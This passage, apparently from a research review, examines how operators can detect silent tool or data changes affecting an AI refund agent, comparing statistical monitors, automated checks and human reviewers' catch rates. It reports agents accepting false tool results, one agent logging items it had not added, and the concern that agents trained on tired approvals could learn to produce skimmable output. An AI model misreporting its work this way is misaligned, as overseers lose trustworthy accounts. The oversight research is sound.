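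Cao tested these rules on US census survey records from 2018, using a model trained on Californians to predict income. Partway through each run, the records switched from California to another place. The average inputs shifted by a similar amount for Washington, DC (0.76 on Cao's scale) and South Dakota (0.68). But the model's error rate fell from 17.1 to 14.9 percent in DC and rose to 27.8 percent in South Dakota. The highest acceptable rate was 20.1 percent, so only the South Dakota shift was harmful.

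The table below shows the average delays for South Dakota with a normal review budget of 1 percent. The last column converts them to time at the refund agent's rate of 2,000 proposals a day.

| How records were chosen for review | Records until the alarm | Time at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| At random, at a fixed 1 percent | about 82,900 | 41 days |
| From past reviews (best of three rules) | about 4,000 | 2 days |
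| Input trigger | about 1,160 | 14 hours |
| Every record | about 880 | 11 hours |

The trigger did nearly as well as full review. When Cao cut the budget to 0.2 percent, the trigger's delay rose only to about 1,290 records, while the delay for the best rule based on past reviews rose to about 16,300. The fixed random sample, which is closest to what the refund shop does, did by far the worst. Most of its disadvantage disappears if reviews can increase in response to flags, even without input monitoring.

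The results are very different if the inputs don't change. Cao kept the Californian records and reversed whether the model was right or wrong on a random 15 percent of them, which raised the error rate to 27.0 percent. At the 1 percent budget, a rule based on past reviews took about 4,900 records on average to raise the alarm. The input trigger took at least 136,000 on average, and in 153 of 500 runs it raised no alarm within 200,000 records. Variant B is close to this case if the monitor tracks only the mean price.

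A hybrid that gave half the budget to each method took about 9,600 records on these unchanged inputs. It was about as fast as the trigger alone on the harmful input shifts. The hybrid seems a good compromise for an operator who doesn't know what kind of change to expect.

The trigger's other weakness is that it calls for heavy review even when a shift is harmless. In DC, where the model had improved, it called for review of 99.8 to 99.9 percent of the records after the switch. The budget limits reviews only while the inputs look normal, and they never looked normal again. The refund shop would need 100 hours of review a day throughout a holiday sale.

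Cao also tried a version that accepts the new inputs as normal once reviews show that the error rate is below the limit. This cut the reviewed share in DC to about 2 percent over the whole period and caught the harmful shifts just as quickly. But the method requires at least 2,000 reviews before it accepts the new inputs, which would still take the shop 100 hours after each harmless shift. Cao tested this version only on the income data. On a second task, predicting travel times, the ordinary trigger sent 99.98 percent of the records to review after a harmless switch to Alaska.

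### Correcting machine judgements with human ones

Software can also judge the refunds themselves. The shop could have a second language model check all 2,000 proposals, but this machine judge would make mistakes of its own, and nobody could tell from its verdicts alone how many. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few human reviews to correct many machine judgements. Their estimate of the error rate is

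R = ηM + (H − ηM′)

M is the share of unreviewed proposals that the machine judge marks as wrong. Among reviewed proposals, H is the share that people flag, and M′ is the share that the machine judge marks as wrong. The weight η determines how much the machine judgements count.

Suppose the judge marks 10 percent of the unreviewed refunds as wrong. Among 1,200 reviewed refunds, it marks 10.5 percent, while people flag 5 percent. With η = 1, the estimate is 10 + (5 − 10.5) = 4.5 percent. The judge is far too strict, but its strictness appears in both M and M′ and cancels out. Its lower rate on the unreviewed refunds suggests that the reviewed ones happened to be slightly worse than the rest, so the human figure of 5 percent is probably a little high. Corrections like this make the estimate less noisy, which can justify an alarm sooner.

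The method sets η from recent data, giving the machine judgements more weight when they agree more closely with people's. Its false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how poor the machine judge is.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions. At each step they had one answer with a known correct label and 15 that only a machine judge had assessed. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the error rate since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. A method that combined both kinds of answer raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the labelled answers alone. The combined method's alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five judges and at step 450 with the strongest. In a second test, on increasingly noisy images, errors passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and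 labels alone at about 800, while a method that used no labels raised none in the period studied.

The delay after the limit was crossed fell by 12 to 20 percent in the two main comparisons, and by about a third with the best judge. These gains are modest, given that the method needs 15 machine judgements for each human one. The tests allowed a 25 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter setting would lengthen all the delays. Still, machine judgements are cheap, and the reviewers have no extra work.

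The gain isn't guaranteed, either. The combined estimate can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the method has to allow for larger swings, and a weak judge may not reduce the noise enough to compensate. In variant B, a judge that reads the same lookup result as the agent would approve the $95 coat refund. Reviewers with the payment record would still raise the estimate, but the judge wouldn't make the alarm go off sooner.

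A shop would also have to change what the method measures. Zhang and colleagues track the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record hides a new problem. Suppose the error rate jumps by 2 percentage points and the shop tolerates a rise of 1 point. The running average then crosses the limit only after the agent has made as many proposals after the jump as before it, which would take another year if the agent had already done a year of good work. Restarting the average every few weeks would reduce the delay.

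### Monitoring with no reviews at all

Some methods try to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones without human verdicts. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. They track the share of cases with a high predicted error and raise an alarm if that share grows. The second model doesn't have to be very good at predicting the size of each error. In tests on four datasets, it explained less than 30 percent of the variation in the errors but picked out between 40 and 90 percent of the cases with large errors. After deployment, usually no more than a quarter of the cases it picked were wrongly picked.

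The method's limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if good decisions with a high predicted error don't become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim this always holds exactly, though they found only small violations in their tests. A holiday sale with many unusual but correct refunds might violate it more seriously. In variant B, the danger is instead that the method misses the change, because the second model is unlikely to predict an error for a refund based on a believable price.

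Nguyen and colleagues monitor disagreement between models. Their method samples many versions of a model that fit the original data about equally well, and finds the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. If that disagreement is unusually high on new data, the method raises an alarm. The reasoning is that equally good versions tend to differ where the original data offered little guidance, and the deployed model is more likely to be wrong there.

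This can work with very few cases. With the false-alarm rate set at 10 percent, the method detected a harmful shift from samples of 50 unlabelled cases 69 percent of the time for heart disease records from different hospitals, 74 percent for a new set of photographs and 99 percent for tissue slides. With samples of 10, the rates were 38, 40 and 89 percent. The heart disease results varied widely between runs. The method also raised few alarms on later hospital records where a model that predicted deaths had lost almost no accuracy, which is an advantage over a trigger that responds to any input shift.

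But the proof that links disagreement to errors assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, and variant B violates this assumption. Before the change, a lookup result with a price of $110 and a voucher of $15 meant that the purchase price was $110 before the voucher, so the correct refund was $95. After the change, the same result can belong to the $100 coat, for which the correct refund is $85. Every plausible version of the agent would answer $95, so the method would find no disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that their method can fail on some harmful shifts even when correct answers stay the same. If the largest disagreement on the new data is no higher than on the old, the detection rate stays near the false-alarm rate however many cases the operator collects.

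Dolin and colleagues point out that tests for input shifts rest on a similar assumption, that the relation between inputs and correct answers hasn't changed. They add that operators typically can't verify this without testing it directly. A direct test needs correct answers from both before and after the change. For the refund agent, these have to come from the payment records, which either a reviewer opens or software compares with the price field, if someone has thought to set that up.

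## Experiments on people who check agents' work

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers flag 40 percent of the wrong refunds they check. Experiments suggest this is a reasonable middle value, but measured catch rates range from about 5 percent to 75 percent. All of these experiments concern mistakes in an agent's own work. None altered a tool or data source behind an agent to see whether reviewers would notice, so applying the results to silent changes takes some care.

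### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew basic Python six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, run it, edit it or question the agent before handing it off. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the fault. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

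Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. They recognised another four but failed to fix them. A refund reviewer only has to flag an error, so 32 of 71, or 45 percent, is the better estimate of a catch rate. The number of fixes varied widely between tasks:

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |
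| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended a second class | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list by request time | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge tags regardless of capital letters | Treats capitals as different again when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Total a member's charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

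This spread matters more to the refund shop than the average does, because nobody can know beforehand which kind of error a silent change will cause. If a tool change affects 5 percent of refunds and reviewers catch 8 percent of the errors, the shop needs about 720 reviews, or 18 days, for a 95 percent chance of one catch. If they catch 75 percent, it needs 79 reviews, or two days. If the shop relies on the overall flag rate, it waits nine months in the first case and just over four days in the second.

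Asking reviewers how sure they are wouldn't help much. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they left a silent defect in place. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of that difference may be the time it takes to fix a defect after spotting it. Doubling the length of each review also halves the number of reviews a team can do in a fixed two hours, so the team would catch more defects only if the catch rate more than doubled.

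In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, for instance by entering a charge and an equal refund and getting a balance other than zero. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases (86 percent). Participants therefore had more trouble finding the right evidence than understanding it, although those who thought of the right test probably also understood the task better.

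Participants fixed 27.8 percent of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51.4 percent in the second, after seeing how their first-round solutions had performed. They didn't check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the gain, and some participants said they had begun to suspect a trap. The first-round figure is probably the better guide to how reviewers perform when they have no particular reason to expect an error.

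Suspicion may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, it makes random review samples less effective. When a change affects 5 percent of refunds, the affected ones appear on average 20 reviews apart, and the reviewer has probably relaxed by the time the next one arrives. This is another reason to check several similar refunds immediately after a flag, while the reviewer is still suspicious.

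### Faster reviews without more catches

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display would raise the catch rate. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that works in a web browser.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the standard display, which lists the agent's steps and shows screenshots. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 price comparisons. The price comparisons were for annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

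The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished task. Participants identified 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, which may account for some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

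For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the standard one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the standard one. Overall accuracy was 77.1 percent with the new interface and 72.9 with the standard one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people.

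The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old interface. Participants' confidence in the wrong answers they accepted did change, rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Checking all answers, right and wrong, took only 5 percent less time, which would let the refund shop check 42 refunds a day instead of 40.

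Reviewers outside software have had similar catch rates. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and caught 44 percent of the planted errors. They also disputed 10 percent of the correct assessments. If the refund shop's reviewers had the same rates, a change that affects 5 percent of refunds would raise the flag rate by only 0.05 × (44 − 10) = 1.7 percentage points, because reviewers would have flagged a tenth of those refunds anyway. Detecting that rise over a 10 percent baseline would take about 2,000 reviews, or 50 days.

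### Rare errors

Errors were common in these experiments. Two thirds of the programming tasks contained a defect, and half the answers in the last interface study were wrong. The refund shop's reviewers normally flag only about one refund in thirty, and people tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare.

Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with people who searched displays for a target. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies have replicated the effect many times. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other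 items about as well, but needed more evidence before reporting one. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in this threshold, so the average shift in the literature is probably too high.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players found 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A silent change may cause a kind of error that reviewers have never seen, which makes them more likely to miss it early, when catching it would be most useful.

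The effect could be smaller for refund reviewers than for people in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and refund reviewers seldom get that feedback. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people could correct if they had the chance. Someone who spends three minutes on a refund and can reopen it should make fewer of these errors. However, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to drifting attention, which seems just as likely in an office.

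Labelling images is more like reviewing refunds than searching for letters on a screen is. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones. They received no feedback during the main task, but they knew how rare cancerous cells were. Refund reviewers also know that most refunds are fine, so rarity may make them miss bad refunds even without feedback. Rarity probably lowers catch rates in office review too, but the laboratory figures can't show by how much.

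Adding reviewers can make detection worse if their decisions are combined by majority vote. In the same experiment, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did. This happens whenever individuals are more likely to miss an error than to catch it. If three refund reviewers each catch 40 percent of errors and err independently, their majority vote catches only 35 percent. Acting whenever at least one of them flags a refund would catch 78 percent. But if the three reviewers each checked different refunds, they would catch about 50 percent more wrong refunds than that for the same work, so a larger sample is better than repeated review for finding a silent change.

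### Approval fatigue

People who supervise agents also get many requests, nearly all of which they should approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026. That rate alone is little evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are probably safe.

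A test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence. Hyrax, a site for software developers, reports that Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the classifier doing better, since it was making the classifier the default. But such a steep decline in the testers' performance would matter even if they really blocked somewhat more commands than reported.

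If the catch rate fell from 17 to 5 percent, the refund shop would need 30 days instead of 9 to have a 95 percent chance of at least one catch. The threshold of 50 requests may not apply to refunds, since approving a command can take seconds and a refund review takes three minutes. Still, splitting the 40 daily reviews among several people would be a simple precaution.

### Evidence from an independent source

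Even an alert reviewer can't see an error that the screen doesn't show, such as variant B's wrong price when only the lookup result is visible. The agent can't see it either, and agents often accept believable wrong values. Participants in the programming experiment had written requirements to compare the code with, so their catch rates overstate how often reviewers would catch this kind of change.

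Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a similar problem in the pizza task. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The new interface in the third study had the same weakness by design. It relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. One participant in the second study objected that citations lead people along the agent's own path, and that "we cannot validate by other sources."

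Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Some also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although agents sometimes write those tests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human oversight works only if people can see what an agent is doing without relying on the agent's own account.

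For the coat, an invoice stored at the time of purchase would show that the customer paid $85. But the shop has to know where the invoice gets its figures, because a new copy generated from the altered price field will repeat the error. The card processor's record is safer because it doesn't depend on the lookup tool. A second reviewer who reads the same lookup result adds no independent evidence.

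The programming experiment offers some evidence that such records would help a lot, since participants recognised the defect in 86 percent of the cases where they had revealing evidence. The shop wouldn't have to open the payment record for every review. Suppose it does so for ten refunds a day, at five minutes each, and spends the rest of its two hours on 23 ordinary reviews. If reviewers catch 90 percent of variant B's errors with the record open, the shop has a 95 percent chance of catching one within about a week, whereas without the record it would probably never catch one.

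Human reviewers are most useful where software can't easily make the comparison. For example, it may take judgement to interpret independent evidence such as a scanned supplier invoice or an email exchange about a partial return.

### Whether using agents erodes oversight

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer." Repeated approvals wear down reviewers' attention, the volume of an agent's output makes it hard to keep up, and the agent takes over the work through which people learned to recognise mistakes. This argument extends what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that operators of a highly automated system lose the skills they need when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on people's approvals, so if tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, agents could learn to produce more of it.

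Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others. Anthropic's test supports the claim about attention, at least within a session. The claim about skills rests largely on older research on automation and on studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. None of the experiments on agents' work followed reviewers for months to see whether their catch rates fell. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agentic tools and success at fixing silent defects, though a single session with 36 people is a weak test of gradual decline. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, so if heavy use of agents does erode programming skill, reviewers could end up fixing far fewer defects.

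The main reply is that design, training and feedback can raise catch rates. The improvement between rounds in the programming experiment and the 65 percent catch rate with the list of requirements both support this. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but doubt that they are enough, partly because explanations can encourage misplaced trust. The third interface study supports this concern, since the new display raised people's confidence in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

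Feedback can make people miss fewer errors or more. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform, where 20 percent of the unlabelled cell images were cancerous. Participants received feedback on a separate set of images mixed in with these. When 20 percent of the feedback images were also cancerous, people missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled set. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the low-prevalence effect larger. Both results are consistent with people learning from feedback how often to expect an error. A refund reviewer who keeps hearing that another approval was correct may therefore become less careful.

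This supports planting errors, though Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that known targets mixed into a search mainly helped people find similar targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also raised false alarms.

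Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also suggest that reviewers record their own answer before seeing the agent's, so that it doesn't anchor theirs. This suits refunds well if the reviewer uses the payment record. In variant B, the reviewer would write down $85 for the coat, and the agent's $95 would then be hard to overlook.

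## Experiments on automated detectors

Researchers test automated detectors much as they test reviewers, by introducing faults and counting how many each detector catches. Most of these experiments alter a tool or its data, so they are more directly relevant to silent changes than the experiments on reviewers are. The same kind of detector can catch almost every fault in one experiment and none in another, depending on what the researchers changed.

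### Schema checks and mined rules

A schema check covers only the form of a tool call or a tool's response. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, from October 2026, tested a validator that checked the tool name, required fields and argument structure in calls from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers then changed the interfaces by adding outdated examples to the tools' descriptions, renaming parameters and adding similar tools to the list. These changes made the model fail on tasks it had previously solved, 22 in one set and 45 in another. The validator missed only two of these failures.

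If one also counts tasks that the model had failed from the start, the validator caught 74 percent of the wrong calls in the first set and 87 percent in the second. The published counts imply that it flagged no correct calls, as expected, because a correct call has to fit the schema.

These results provide little evidence about silent changes, because none of the alterations affected what a tool did or what its answers meant. Even renaming or reordering parameters cut accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on the first set of tasks, compared with 1.3 for outdated examples and 4.7 for a single added tool. When the model received the validator's error messages and tried again, it fixed 19 of the 22 failures and 33 of the 45.

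*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which the form stays the same but the content is wrong. Its agents handled customer requests for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The researchers moved a return flight to an earlier date, changed the type of payment, swapped the option a customer had ordered (such as a colour), or blocked a booking change while the tool still reported success. A schema validator that checked the tools' answers raised no alarm in any of the 120 runs with such a fault or the 40 runs without one.

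A schema check therefore catches almost every change to an input's structure but misses wrong values in a valid format, such as variant B's prices. The refund shop should still have one because it takes few resources to run, but a long period without alerts would not be evidence that the prices are correct.

He, Dong and colleagues also tested invariants, which are rules that software had inferred from clean database records. An invariant states something that has held in every record so far, for instance that a return flight never leaves before the outbound one. The published rates imply that this check flagged 103 of the 120 faulty runs and none of the 40 clean ones. The researchers scored it less favourably because they wanted to know whether the agent had relied on the false value, and the check also flagged 29 of the 32 faulty runs in which the agent had not. An operator who wants to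 know whether a tool has changed would count those 29 as correct alarms.

That is an impressive result for a method that needs no human labels, but the clean runs used the same kind of orderly data from which the software had inferred the rules. A real shop constantly adds products and promotions, and some of them would break a rule without doing any harm. Forty clean runs without an alarm are also compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 7 percent, which would mean 140 false alarms a day for the refund agent. In variant B, the most useful rule would be that the price minus the discount equals the amount the customer paid, but software can infer that rule only if it reads the payment data.

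### Statistical drift tests

A drift test looks at many values together and asks whether they still come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many versions of such tests on two standard sets of small images. They first condensed each image into a few numbers. For each number, a common test (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test) then measures the largest gap between the old and new distributions:

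Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

F(z) is the share of values at or below z, and the maximum is over all z. With K numbers per image, the test raises an alarm if any of the K p-values is below 0.05/K, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent.

Rabanser and colleagues added noise to the images, removed images of one class or made other changes, usually to 10, 50 or 100 percent of the affected group. They tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images. The best approach overall was to condense each image with a pretrained classifier and compare the outputs. For the refund agent, this suggests monitoring the proposals as well as the inputs, for example the share of refunds that equal the full price. That share would rise in variant A, where the discount field comes back blank.

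The formula also shows why small changes are hard to find. If the shop knows its old distribution well, a gap becomes significant once it exceeds roughly 1.36/√n, where n is the number of new orders. Variant A raises the share of blanks by 5 percentage points, so the gap is 0.05 and the test needs about 740 orders. Variant B raises prices by 10 percent on one order in twenty. If prices follow a log-normal distribution whose standard deviation equals its mean, the largest gap is 0.0023 and the test needs about 350,000 orders, or half a year, which is no better than monitoring the mean price.

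Kore and colleagues found that detection also depended on sample size in their hospital X-rays. When they raised the proportion of male patients, a drift test on 500 images never came close to significance. With 4,000 images, the test detected the change only once the increase reached 40 percent. A large hospital might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one would need months.

Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients in ways that Kore and colleagues couldn't explain. The test detected a 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30 percent increase for patients over 65. An operator therefore can't assume a monitor that catches one change will catch another of the same size. It would be sensible to alter some stored data and see what the monitor detects before relying on it.

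The same study helps explain why a measured error rate can stay flat while the inputs change. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, the classifier's average scores across 14 diseases moved by less than 3 percent, while its scores for individual diseases moved more. An overall flag rate can hide a change in the same way, which is another reason to have reviewers tag each flag with its cause.

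Later work paid more attention to whether people can act on the alarms. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) describes data validation in production machine-learning systems at Meta. Its method, GATE, summarises each batch of data and aims for high precision, meaning that a large share of its alerts are genuine, without engineers having to tune the limits by hand. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applied control charts to medical images in a simulation of 100 images a day for 60 days. The charts detected switches from chest X-rays to other images, from adults to children and from one data source to another. These changes are far larger than a wrong price on one order in twenty.

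Later researchers also studied whether a shift does any harm. Rabanser and colleagues had already proposed a simple way to find out by obtaining correct answers for the new examples that look least like the old ones and checking the model's accuracy on them. Cao's input trigger follows the same idea by sending more proposals to reviewers after a shift.

### Checks of stated assumptions

One reason drift tests can't tell harmful changes from harmless ones is that they have no information about how the agent uses each value. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, try to supply that information. Their system, SkillGuard, monitors skills, which are written procedures that an agent reuses, for instance to deploy a service or write tests. It works in three steps:

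1. Software searches the skill for explicit mentions of things outside it, such as web addresses, version numbers and configuration files. A language model adds assumptions that are harder to find by pattern, such as the expected format of a response.
2. The language model marks each item as operational if the skill relies on it, or incidental if it only appears in, say, a comment or an example.
3. Software checks the operational items against current evidence, such as package registries and the responses of web addresses, and reports those that no longer hold.

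The second step is the important one because an outdated version number is harmless in a comment but may break the skill in an installation command.

To measure false alarms, Fan and colleagues used 599 cases in which nothing important had changed. In 49 the skill was identical, in 300 only its formatting differed, and in 250 some value had changed harmlessly. SkillGuard raised no alarm in any of them. Simpler probes that tested every mention had a false-positive rate of 40 percent. For an operator with 50 unaffected skills, that would mean about 20 false alarms per scan. With SkillGuard, the expected number would be about 0.3 at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

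Its detection rate is less impressive. When Fan and colleagues supplied a list of known changes, SkillGuard matched 76 percent of them to the right assumptions with the best of five language models, but only 24 percent with the worst. In a small breakdown by type, SkillGuard with the best model caught all eight changes of web address or version, but only three of five schema changes. Some assumptions were never listed, and others had no reliable source to check against.

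Operators have no list of changes, so a test on live conditions is more informative for them. Fan and colleagues first established that 22 of 49 real skills had gone out of date, then ran SkillGuard on all 49. It flagged 14 skills, 12 of which were out of date, for a precision of 86 percent and a detection rate of 55 percent.

The precision partly reflects how common outdated skills were in this test. If only one skill in 50 were out of date, the same detection rate and 7 percent false-positive rate would give a precision of about 13 percent. However, the two apparent false alarms turned out on re-examination to be genuine changes, so the real false-positive rate may be much lower, though two cases are too few to be sure.

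Alarms that name the broken assumption also make repairs easier. A language model repaired 25 of 32 skills on the first attempt when given SkillGuard's findings, compared with 2 of 20 when told only that the skill was out of date. With a plain description of the change, it repaired 12 of 20, so much of the benefit seems to come from knowing what changed. An operator using a drift monitor that reports an unusual distribution would still have to work out what had changed.

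The refund shop could list its own assumptions, including that the price field holds the price paid. No public registry can confirm that assumption, but listing it would at least show that nobody is checking it.

A check also needs suitable test inputs. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that needed repairs after upgrades to Python, Node.js or the database program SQLite. In one example, a summing function became more accurate, so its results no longer matched totals already stored in a ledger. Across 52 tasks, a check that ran the repaired program on typical inputs passed 41 percent of the wrong repairs. The figure was 57 percent where the upgrade had changed results without raising an error.

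Chen and colleagues then added one input that exercised the change described in the release notes. The check now passed 6.5 percent of all wrong repairs and 8 percent of those made after silent changes, and it still rejected only 1 percent of correct repairs. A language model given the release notes but not the repaired program wrote inputs that worked nearly as well.

In another test, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from prepared fragments. The improved check passed about 11 percent of the wrong programs from two open-weight models, but 48 percent of those from GPT-5.6-luna, a stronger model that made fewer mistakes. The errors that stronger models still make may therefore be harder to catch.

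Silent changes have no release notes, so the shop has to guess which inputs would reveal a problem. A test order without a voucher, for example, could never expose variant A.

### Agents as their own detectors

An agent reads every answer from its tools but often misses a wrong value that looks plausible. In Kraishan's study of 1,920 trials, with six models on 24 tasks, agents reported a problem in 58.8 percent of trials with a plausible wrong value and in 26.8 percent of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. They detected about 91 percent of explicit errors, whether a call timed out, a tool was missing or a parameter had been renamed.

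A false-alarm rate of 26.8 percent is too high for anyone to investigate every report. At those rates, the refund agent would report a problem in about 536 proposals on a normal day and 568 after a change that affected 5 percent of orders. Only one in ten of those 568 reports would concern an affected refund.

The total could still be useful, because software can count complaints across all 2,000 daily proposals. By the formula used for human reviewers' flag rate, the shop would need about 4,800 proposals to detect the rise from 26.8 to 28.4 percent. That takes 2.4 days, compared with two weeks for reviewers who check 40 refunds a day. But the calculation assumes that the normal complaint rate is stable and known precisely. Kraishan's wrong numbers were also off by 20 to 60 percent, while variant B's prices are off by only 10 percent. If the complaint rate rose half as much as a result, detection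 would take about four times as long.

Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, along with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Qwen3. These models were between one and two years old when the study appeared in October 2026. The reasoning versions detected faults less often than their counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points on average, though they changed their plans more often afterwards. Longer reasoning therefore does not guarantee that a model will check its inputs more carefully.

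Kraishan added an instruction for agents to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. Agents detected 60.6 percent of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6 percent with it, which is no real change. The test covered only one wording and the two Claude versions, so other instructions could work better. The scores came from what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it.

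Other tests show the same gap between errors and bad data. Mazumder and Lia tested five agent set-ups on ten scenarios for each type of fault. The set-ups handled an average of 8.6 to 9.4 scenarios correctly when a tool failed, but only 5.0 when the data was stale, 5.2 when it was contradictory and 4.6 when the tool returned an answer to the wrong question. Across all 40 scenarios with faulty data, which also include empty results, DeepSeek-v4-pro did best, with 29 correct, and the older Llama 3.3 did worst, with 13.

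Mazumder and Lia also wrapped Llama's tools in software that retried failed calls or handled unexpected formats. Retrying raised Llama's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. Its score on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 whatever they added, because a second request to a stale source returns the same stale value.

Newer models still often accept wrong values. He, Dong and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and two DeepSeek models. In the main analysis, the agents relied on the false information in 386 of 498 runs, or 78 percent. In all 149 runs with an altered return flight, they accepted the new return date even though the same answer showed that the outbound flight left after that date.

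The models differed more when a tool falsely reported that it had changed a booking. GPT-5.6-luna saw the unchanged booking before reporting back in all 29 of its runs, and accepted the false report only once. DeepSeek-v4-pro never saw the unchanged booking and accepted the report in all 30 of its runs. When the researchers removed a cue that had prompted agents to read the booking again, four of the models accepted the report in all 115 runs, up from 76.

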